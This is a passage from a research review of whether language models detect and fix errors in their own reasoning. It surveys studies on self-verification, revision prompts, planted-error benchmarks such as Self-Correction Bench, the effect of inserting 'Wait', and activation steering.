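The paper's abstract lists self-correction after an initial error among the things that often accompany failure, but successful correction appears to have been very rare. Some outputs contained more than one tagged answer, and Panda and colleagues also calculated accuracy with credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output. This raised the average by only 0.03 percentage points, or about one problem in 3,000. Three models often gave their first answer early and then wrote at length, so they had room to give a better one.

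This measure covers only what a model does after it has given an answer. If a model fixed a wrong step in its working before answering, the answer counted as right the first time. The result is good evidence that these models rarely replaced a wrong final answer with the right one, but it does not show how often they fixed intermediate steps.

Many outputs contained no readable answer. The share with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could account for up to 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped in those cases, and the extra text might have made it harder to finish.

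Other outputs ended too early. Panda and colleagues compared the number of labelled steps in each output with the number required. Between the shortest and longest problems, the share of outputs with exactly the right number fell by 57 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and by 54 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The count relied on labels such as "Step 12", so it would miss unlabelled steps. Missing steps were clearer in the MD5 runs, where seven of the longer runs jumped from round 39 straight to round 48. None of the successful runs did so. A model could detect such a gap by counting, without redoing any arithmetic.

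Panda and colleagues' published prompt may have contributed to the unfinished procedures. It asks the model to show every intermediate step, but also says that the output must contain only the tagged answer. Often, gpt-oss-120b answered very early without writing out the steps, so it had no written work to check. That may have been a reasonable reading of contradictory instructions.

### Steps that fail again and again

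If a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones, it should do better when it can't see them. Pushkin and Abbé tested this on two puzzles in *LEAD* (2026). They supplied the best strategy and had reasoning models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, make each move in a separate request that contained only the current position. The models usually did better this way than when they produced the whole solution at once.

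In one of the puzzles, Checkers Jumping, models almost never got most moves wrong, but on the larger boards they got a few wrong more than half of the time. On those moves, a majority vote over repeated attempts settled on the same wrong answer. Different models failed on different moves, so the puzzle itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A simple retry is useless against recurring errors like these.

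Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves at a time whenever their attempts at the next move disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles of 195 moves, whereas predicting each move in isolation had failed on anything longer than 143. Their explanation is that a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. A model may therefore be able to correct a step after seeing its consequences, even when repeating the step doesn't help.

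### Chains of logic

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested forward chaining in logic, which involves no arithmetic, by having models link simple equivalences. The non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong in about 4.4% of cases when one link was enough, but its performance collapsed when it needed two. DeepSeek-R1's error rate stayed below 1%, though it rose slowly as chains grew longer.

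In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", with meaningless labels, and asked whether the last fact was true. Unlike in the results above, most models were almost perfect at every length. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could get full marks without following the chain.

A variant of the test measures checking more directly. The rules imply an intermediate fact that a separate line declares false, so to notice the conflict, a model has to compare a fact it derived with one it was given. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. Non-reasoning models scored essentially zero, and reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. However, the prompt didn't specify "Indeterminate" as the answer when the rules conflicted, and the non-reasoning models were limited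 to short outputs. Some of them may have noticed the contradiction and still answered "True".

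## What happens when a model is told to check

Most of the tests above didn't tell the model to check its work. An experimenter can also show the model its own answer, tell it to look for mistakes and let it answer again. This tests the ability explanation directly, because a model that can't improve its answers when told to check would probably gain nothing by checking unprompted. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2022, and the result depends heavily on the model and the task.

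### Early gains and where they came from

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reported one of the first successes in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*. They had two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models write several answers to each problem. A program then added each answer to the problem as a known fact, hid one of the original numbers and asked the model to work out the hidden number. The program kept the answer that most often led the model to recover the hidden numbers. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, this raised the stronger model's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1%. The weaker model gained less than a tenth of a percentage point.

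However, a majority vote can also choose among several answers. Voting alone brought the stronger model to 78.0%, and adding the backward check raised that by only 0.3 percentage points, to 78.3%.

Other early methods had the model criticise and rewrite its answer, and their inventors reported larger gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to the answer key. In two of the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model never revised a right answer. The key supplied a perfect check, with d = 1 and f = 0 in the terms used earlier.

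Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
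| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Multiple-choice tests overstate how well a method works when it uses the answer key to reject wrong answers, because each rejection rules out an option. With the same feedback, a program that never repeated an answer would eventually get every question right. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers as well as wrong ones when asked to revise.

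Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the request. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on other models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200, when it was asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62% to 58% after one round with this wording, but to 43.5% with another. More neutral wording avoided much of the drop, but no wording raised accuracy.

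Some gains came from feedback that clarified the task, not from the model finding its mistakes. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that every word must appear, but the feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

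### Finding an error and repairing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2, had people mark the first wrong step in most of them, and asked five models to name that step or report that there was none. These included 300 solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems, with five steps on average. At least three people marked each arithmetic solution, and they almost always agreed.

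GPT-4 did best on the arithmetic, with 44%. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro scored between 20% and 26%, depending on the prompt. Since 62 of the 300 solutions contained no mistake, a program that always answered "no mistake" would have scored about 21%. These three models could therefore barely locate arithmetic errors, even in five-step solutions. Asking about each step separately didn't help GPT-4, and across the models it led to more false alarms on solutions without mistakes.

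Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could repair its mistakes when given their true location. A program cut the solution off before the wrong step, had the model rewrite that step up to eight times until it differed from the original, and then let the model finish. This procedure corrected 18% of the wrong arithmetic answers and spoiled none of the 45 right ones. With a randomly chosen location, it corrected 11% of the wrong answers and spoiled 9% of the right ones. On a task of following objects through a series of swaps, it corrected 44% of the wrong answers when given the true location.

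The paper's title therefore overstates the model's ability to correct arithmetic, where about four in five wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model restarted at the right place. Some of these solutions may have gone wrong again at a later step. But Tyen and colleagues also found that the new step was often identical to the old one, even with more random sampling, so many of PaLM 2's mistakes were evidently ones it tends to repeat.

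A hint that points to the wrong step can be worse than no hint. In the experiment on word problems described earlier, Li also had each model name the faulty step and then try to repair the solution using that hint. GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors with its own hint and 26.8% without it, while Claude 3 Haiku corrected 12.8% with the hint and 29.1% without it. The third model, DeepSeek, corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, but 30 errors are too few to tell that difference from chance.

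Li also had the models classify their own errors. GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of them as calculation errors. DeepSeek, which was right far more often, labelled only 22% that way and attributed the rest to faulty logic or misreading the problem. A model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again, so the difference in error types could explain why stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. The evidence is weak because the labels came from the models themselves and Li didn't calculate repair rates for each type.

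Newer models are much better at finding arithmetic errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the error-location test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* On arithmetic, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 91% and the smaller reasoning model QwQ scored 90%. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 76%, the same as its thinking version, though on sorting words alphabetically the non-reasoning version scored 3% and the thinking version 51%. So at least one non-reasoning model could locate most arithmetic errors in another model's work when told to look. If such a model doesn't check its own arithmetic, a general inability to recognise wrong steps doesn't explain it well.

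### Rejecting correct answers

A check can also do harm by rejecting correct work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a simple program can verify. The problems included the Game of 24, graph colouring and Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to restack a set of blocks. "Mystery" Blocksworld renamed the actions so that common sense was no help.

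In one experiment, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate request. If it rejected the solution, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the experiment was also run with a reliable outside program that judged the solutions instead and pointed out the first error.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Wrong solutions GPT-4 rejected (d) | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected (f) |
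|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 90% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 93% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 81% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 99% | 97% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected right solutions (f) slightly more often than wrong ones (d), so it failed the condition that d must exceed f. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly every solution and ran out of rounds. Its judgement improved the results only in ordinary Blocksworld.

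The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because a check with those rates should have helped. GPT-4's written criticisms may be the reason. They tended to include wrong suggestions, and the prompt for each new attempt included all the earlier attempts and criticisms. GPT-4 also marked some expressions as wrong after correctly working out that they came to 24.

GPT-4 could retry, but it lacked a reliable way to tell when an answer was good enough to keep. When Stechly and colleagues dropped the criticism and sent the same question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer, accuracy reached 28% in the Game of 24, 40% in graph colouring and 68% in Blocksworld.

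Better instructions can make self-checking more effective. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 without an outside verifier and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%. Their prompt listed the conditions each action requires and told the model to go through the plan action by action, checking the conditions and writing down the blocks' new positions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld.

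When a model fails to find its errors, the cause may be a vague request as much as a missing ability. This makes the 2023 results weaker evidence that models were incapable of checking. However, a model that checks well only when given a procedure may be unable to devise one unprompted. This matters less in arithmetic, where the obvious procedure is to redo the calculation.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

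Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, carried out a much larger comparison, with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and nine kinds of problem. One model solved the problems and another, or the same one, judged each solution as correct or incorrect. The benefit of the judging is what Lu and colleagues call the verifier gain:

```
verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right
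              − share of all answers that are right
```

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. The model would improve by this much if it retried without limit until the verifier accepted an answer, and if every retry were independent. The verifier's own accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much it helps. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

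The gain from checking was smallest when a model judged its own answers. It was slightly larger when the answers came from another model in the same family, such as a Llama 3 model of a different size, and largest when they came from a different family. More accurate models gained no more from judging their own answers than less accurate ones did, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, since a verifier is less likely to reject a mistake it would make itself.

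*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias on questions about medical images. It also finds that models favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong than when they were right. A general preference for their own writing would not produce that difference.

A review by a different model can still miss many errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

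In Lu and colleagues' comparison, checking helped most in school mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, where the verifier can test a proposed answer against the conditions of the problem. It helped less with questions of factual knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, since the model had no easier way to check the product than to compute it again. A long chain of additions is more like matrix multiplication than Sudoku, unless the model uses a quicker test such as comparing remainders.

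### Results on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked more recent models to revise their answers without outside feedback. Their clearest result came from SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. After revision, accuracy rose from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 79% to 93% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

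The models corrected between half and all of their wrong answers on these puzzles. Mistral Large changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the other four changed less than 1%. A second attempt without checking would hardly have kept the right answers so consistently, so the models must have been telling right answers from wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models had to write a critique of their answer before revising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 12% of its wrong answers to right ones and 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5%, because it started with about eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right answer, the model replaced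 its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt. The contrast between the two tests doesn't depend on that comparison, though. The separate critique may explain part of the contrast, but on another benchmark, where the procedure was always the same, the models also gained more on tasks that two other language models had rated as easy to verify.

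### How much of the gap poor checking explains

The non-reasoning models of 2022 and 2023 may have failed to check their work unprompted mostly because they were bad at checking. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 could hardly locate a wrong step in a short calculation, and revising on request lowered accuracy in every model that Huang and colleagues tested on word problems. Checking unprompted would therefore have helped these models little. Poor checking ability also remains a strong explanation for newer models on questions of knowledge, where the problem often contains nothing to check an answer against.

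The ability explanation is much weaker for arithmetic in later non-reasoning models. Qwen3-30B's 76% in the location test shows that it had the basic skill, although the errors were PaLM 2's, and models find their own errors harder to see. Tsui's low detection rates for models' own errors show how large that difference can be. The ability explanation probably covers mistakes that a model would repeat on a second attempt, but it doesn't cover slips from an unlucky sample, which the model could catch by redoing the step. None of these experiments measured how many of a model's uncorrected errors are of each kind.

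Lu and colleagues found that the models that gained most from being told to check their work tended to be those that rarely checked unprompted, which suggests that ability is not the whole explanation. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Judging their own answers helped the older models but gave the newer ones almost no gain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already caught the errors they could while solving the problem.

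So the older models had some ability to check their work but rarely used it. The request to check may not have been the only reason they used it here. The prompt also told the model that it was a teacher and presented the answer as a student's, so the model was no longer judging text that appeared to be its own.

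## Planted errors: correcting the user but not oneself

In their prompt, Lu and colleagues asked for a check and also changed whose work the answer seemed to be. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* drops the request and changes only where the error appears, so it tests the role explanation directly. The figures here are from the latest version of the benchmark, which Tsui first published in 2025.

### The same error in two places

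Each test item consists of a question and a wrong answer. In one condition, the user's message contains both, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues its own message, which already begins with the wrong answer. The wrong answer is worded identically in both conditions, and neither includes an instruction to check.

The items come from three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as what 1 + 1 is or which letter comes after A, and its planted answers are either off by one or the wrong choice of two numbers. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems, with solutions into which a language model inserted one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 wrong solutions to harder problems, and Tsui rates its errors as the most realistic. One of its problems asks how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent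 can sit around a table with each party together. The solution uses 5!/2 = 60 orders for each five-member party instead of 5! = 120, giving 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

Tsui measures how often the model ends up with the right answer in each condition, and defines the blind spot as the share of accuracy lost when the error moves into the model's own turn:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy, error in the model's turn)
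                 / (accuracy, error in the user's turn)
```

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and in 1.9% when it was in the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. A blind spot of zero would mean the model did equally well in both cases.

Because the measure is a ratio, a small drop in accuracy can produce a large blind spot. On PRM800K-SC, the same model's accuracy fell 16 percentage points, from 18.1% to 2.0%, which is a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on GSM8K-SC fell by twice as many points, from 97.4% to 65.5%, but its blind spot was 33%.

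Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched off, corrected 0.4%. These models can add 1 and 1, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures on this dataset. Sampling more randomly made little difference, nor did allowing longer answers on the harder problems.

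Tsui found the same gap on two logic tasks from Tyen and colleagues' collection of marked solutions. One task is to follow objects through a series of swaps, where each step depends on the one before, as in forward chaining. Llama-3.3-70B scored 93.1% on it when the error was in the user's turn and 12.7% when the error was in the model's own turn. On the other task, logical deduction, the gap was smaller, with scores of 69.4% and 37.1% respectively.

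### Correction words in the tuning data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used for tuning. The typical example in ordinary tuning collections contains no correction words. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170, and 99% of examples contain at least one. The difference is partly due to length, since reasoning models write far more per answer, and a word like "but" often has nothing to do with a mistake. Still, the tested models showed a similar pattern on GSM8K-SC, where they wrote 2.8 times as many correction words in response to the user's errors as in response to errors in their own turn.

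To test whether the data cause the behaviour, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples of reasoning-model output. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

| Dataset | Error in own turn, before → after tuning | Error in user's turn, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% |

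Some of the reduction comes from measuring the blind spot as a ratio. On the first two datasets, the tuned model also got worse at correcting the user's errors, which lowers the measured blind spot. If its accuracy on user errors in GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 44% instead of 35%. But the model did get better at correcting errors in its own turn, with accuracy rising from 1.9% to 36.3%.

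More than 98% of the tuning examples were not mathematical, because the length limit had removed most of the mathematical ones. The tuning therefore can't have taught the model much arithmetic. It more likely taught the model a habit of reviewing what it had written, which carried over to arithmetic.

Reasoning-model output contains more than corrections, so this experiment doesn't prove that the corrections caused the effect. In a comparison run, Tsui kept only the solutions from the same examples, and concludes that the correction text accounts for a large share of the effect. But those solutions often included eliminating wrong options one by one, which resembles trying something and correcting it. Larger-scale tuning had a similar result. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples had blind spots 84.1% smaller than the originals. These experiments changed only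 the tuning stage, not the much larger body of text from which the models had first learned to predict tokens.

### Adding "Wait"

Several reasoning models tend to write "Wait" when they continue from an error in their own turn. QwQ-32B began with it in 72.5% of cases on GSM8K-SC. Tsui therefore added "Wait" after the planted error and let the non-reasoning models continue from there. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

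| Dataset | Error in own turn | Same, with "Wait" | Same, with "But" | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 62.0% |

The word "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of R1, the reasoning model built from V3. "Wait" doesn't indicate the correct value or the kind of mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

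However, people usually write "Wait" when they have noticed a problem, so an objection is the most likely continuation. Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so an objection is always justified. The results therefore provide much evidence about the detection rate d but none about the false-alarm rate f, which would matter if a program inserted "Wait" after every step, including the correct ones.

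*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a related effect in four small open models. Inserting percentages that expressed uncertainty steered the models away from wrong lines of reasoning. The paper concludes that self-correction fails mainly because models don't monitor their reasoning as they write it. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was, so noticing errors was not their only difficulty.

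Chen and colleagues doubt that the word "Wait" itself matters. In their experiment on relabelled claims, they repeated a model's wrong claim in a user message, either alone or with "Wait" in front. Adding "Wait" improved results in only two of 12 combinations of model and task. But every condition already asked the model to audit its reasoning, which left "Wait" little to add. They also never placed the word in the model's own turn, where Tsui had found the effect.

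### Shifting the model's internal state

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the activations towards what they would be if the error were the user's, without changing the text.

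This raised Llama's accuracy at correcting errors in GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9% and a shift in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The direction came from the word problems but also worked on the other two datasets. Qwen's accuracy on the word problems rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, and to 60.8% with a stronger shift, though at that strength even the opposite shift helped a little. The internal signal for the role therefore affects whether a model corrects an error, but even with the shift, neither model corrected errors in its own answers as often as it corrected the user's.

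"Wait" works through a largely separate mechanism. Tsui found that the word barely moved the activations along the conversational-role direction, by less than a twentieth of the smallest shift that clearly helped. The role explanation therefore can't fully explain why these models leave errors alone, since a word can trigger a correction while the model still represents the text as its own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a mathematical origin of the blind spot.

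### The role or the new turn?

Moving an error into the user's message changes what the model has to do next, as well as the label on the error. A user's message calls for a reply, so the model begins a new turn with the whole question in front of it. When the error is in the model's own turn, there may be nothing left to write, since the planted answers to the trivial questions and the committee solution are already complete. The most natural continuation is then to stop, which counts as a failure to correct.

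Tsui acknowledges that the benchmark can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the conversation. One observation suggests that position matters. When Tsui shifted Llama's activations strongly, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn, and only then corrected the error. It apparently treated its own text as a finished message that needed an answer.

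In its reply, the model can also solve the problem from the beginning. If it ignores the wrong solution and reaches the right answer, it gets full marks whether or not it noticed the mistake. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the difference between starting again and carrying on, and have little to do with the model judging others' work more strictly than its own.

Chen and colleagues controlled for some of this. They asked for an audit in every condition, so the model always wrote a new reply. They also tested whether repeating the wrong claim would help. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 23.3% of cases when the second copy was in its own reasoning, and in 70% when it was in a system message labelled as memory. Both conditions repeated the claim and started a new turn, so those factors can't explain the difference.

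Putting the claim in plain brackets, or behind a neutral label with no role attached, also raised the rate, from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, so the role was not the only thing that mattered. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%. The word "memory" therefore accounted for much of the system message's effect, perhaps because it presents the claim as a record that could be out of date or wrong. Each figure rests on just 30 problems, which Chen and colleagues chose because the model had already failed to correct the claim.

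Results also depend on whether the measure is explicit rejection of the claim or a correct final answer. When asked to audit its reasoning, with the claim left in its own turn, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim but still gave the right final answer in 70% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases and gave the right final answer in 76.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can do the checking but haven't learned to treat a statement in their own reasoning as something they can single out and reject. They call what is missing "addressability", and suggest that tuning rewards models far more for responding to outside messages than for responding to their own reasoning.

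In a reverse test, Chen and colleagues planted false claims in problems that the models had solved correctly. Here, the position of the claim did affect final answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave the false claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside.

The evidence therefore supports the role explanation well as a claim about where text appears in a conversation. It gives much less support to the stronger idea that models recognise their own work and judge it more leniently. In Tsui's benchmark, the model had not written the errors planted in its turn.

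### Studies in which models recovered

Silver and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. All seven of their models, including five non-reasoning ones, sometimes recovered after the first 100 tokens of a solution were altered. They conclude that models can correct themselves more often than researchers commonly believe.

Some of these recoveries involved real checks. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 apartments each, and three quarters of the apartments are occupied. The altered text gave 6 apartments per floor. Llama-3.3-70B carried on with that number until it got 67.5 occupied apartments. This impossible result led it to go back to the question, find the 8 and start again. In other cases the model never mentioned the error. Given an altered sentence about cartons of 20 servings, Mistral's Nemo 12B divided by 15, the number in the question.

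An earlier study shows how much depends on the kind of error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, changed one number, cut off everything after it and let the same model continue. They confirmed by hand that following the changed number would lead to a wrong answer. With GPT-4 they compared three kinds of error, on four sets of word problems:

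| Kind of error | Example | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | a number from the question, written down wrongly | 95–99% |
| Calculation | 3 × 8 = 22 | 74–79% |
| Propagated calculation | the wrong result, which the text then uses again | 26–54% |

A model can find a copying error by comparing the copied number with the original, which is still in the text. To find a calculation error, it has to redo the step. After a propagated error, the wrong value appears twice, which gives the model more reason to accept it. This fits the context explanation, though the longer wrong passage also puts the model further from the step it would have to redo.

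Models recovered more often from obvious errors. On grade-school problems, when Yee and colleagues increased a number by 101 instead of 1, Llama-3-70B's recovery rate rose from 32% to 79% and GPT-4's from 79% to 98%. Telling the models to notice and fix any mistakes had only a small effect. For Claude 3 Opus, this instruction raised recovery from 70% to 77%, but replacing ten characters of the preceding text with random ones raised it to 99%. Yee and colleagues' interpretation is that the model takes the damaged text as evidence that errors are likely. But almost all of Claude's recoveries were silent, so the damage didn't lead it to write out more checks.

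Yee and colleagues counted a recovery as open if the model commented on the error, redid the calculation or immediately stated the right value. They counted it as silent if the right value appeared later without explanation. When the planted number was too large by 1, GPT-4 recovered openly in 51% of grade-school problems and silently in 28%. Claude 3 Opus recovered openly in under 3% and silently in 65%. Reasoning models can do something similar. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often give a correct final answer even though a planted error has corrupted their written reasoning.

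Only the open recoveries show that the model checked what it had written. In a silent recovery, the network may have worked out the right value internally from the question, without using the wrong line, so a correct final answer is weak evidence of checking.

### Why the results differ

Tsui's conclusions differ from those of Silver and colleagues more than their results do. Both studies gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B solutions to grade-school problems with an error planted in the model's own turn. The two models reached the right answer in 43% and 42% of Silver and colleagues' cases, and in 28% and 58% of Tsui's, an average of about 43% in both studies. Silver and colleagues present this as evidence of an ability that others had overlooked. Tsui compares it with the much higher accuracy that models reach when the user makes the error, a comparison that Silver and colleagues didn't make.

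Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found far higher recovery rates on the same kind of problem. They altered one step of a correct solution, cut off the rest and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B still reached the right answer in 96% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 88%, compared with 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B in Tsui's benchmark.

| Study | Text the model continues from | Right answers on grade-school problems, non-reasoning models |
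|---|---|---|
| Tsui | a solution with one mistake worked into it | 1–58% |
| Silver and colleagues | the model's first 100 tokens, altered so as to lead to a wrong answer | 9–43% |
| Yee and colleagues | the model's correct solution, cut off after one number made too large by 1 | 32–79% |
| Jia and Mu | the model's correct solution, cut off after one altered step | 88–96% |

The results probably differ partly because the experimenters varied in how fully they carried the error through the text. Silver and colleagues asked for alterations that would change the later results, and their example prompt also adjusted the calculation to match. Many of their errors therefore resemble the propagated errors from which GPT-4 seldom recovered. Jia and Mu changed single numbers or operators on these problems. Such a change may sometimes leave the result of the step intact, as when "3 × 12 = 36" becomes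 "7 × 12 = 36". In that case, a model that continues with 36 has not shown that it can recover from an error.

Whether the planted text states a final answer also matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow an answer stated at the end of a solution instead of rederiving it from the steps. Tsui's trivial questions and the committee example end with such an answer, but the other three studies cut the solution off earlier and leave the model some work to do.

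Yee and colleagues also left the error in the model's own message, rather than moving it to the user's, and had the model continue in a new message. This may have raised their recovery rates, which would fit the suspicion that Tsui's blind spot depends partly on whether the model starts a new turn.

Jia and Mu's most informative result for multi-step arithmetic came from a harder test, made up of long arithmetic expressions. Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in nearly two thirds of cases, compared with 4% on the word problems. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from about 12% to about 78%. Jia and Mu had kept only problems that the model could solve without interference, so it didn't fail because the problems were too hard for it. The size of the planted change made almost no difference.

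Their explanation is that the written steps matter more as a problem gets harder for the model. On an easy word problem, a model can reach the answer without relying on every line, so it can ignore a wrong one. In a long calculation, it needs the intermediate results it wrote down, and a wrong one spoils whatever depends on it. The model is therefore least able to recover silently in long chains, where errors do the most damage. There it has to notice the error and redo the step.

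On the easy word problems, Jia and Mu had another language model sort Gemma's continuations, and it labeled only 1.6% as open corrections and 94.5% as silently passing over the error. The exact split is uncertain because the labels depended on the sorting model's instructions. Among continuations on all the tasks in which Gemma had not followed the error to a wrong answer, the share labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89% under different instructions. Two human annotators found that the main set of labels counted too many open corrections, so the true rate of open correction is probably no higher than 1.6%.

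Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Silver and colleagues found that models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on competition mathematics than on grade-school problems. Gemma 2 27B, for example, kept 44% on competition problems and 13% on grade-school ones. Competition solutions are usually longer, so an error in the first 100 tokens may have affected less of the work, but they didn't test this.

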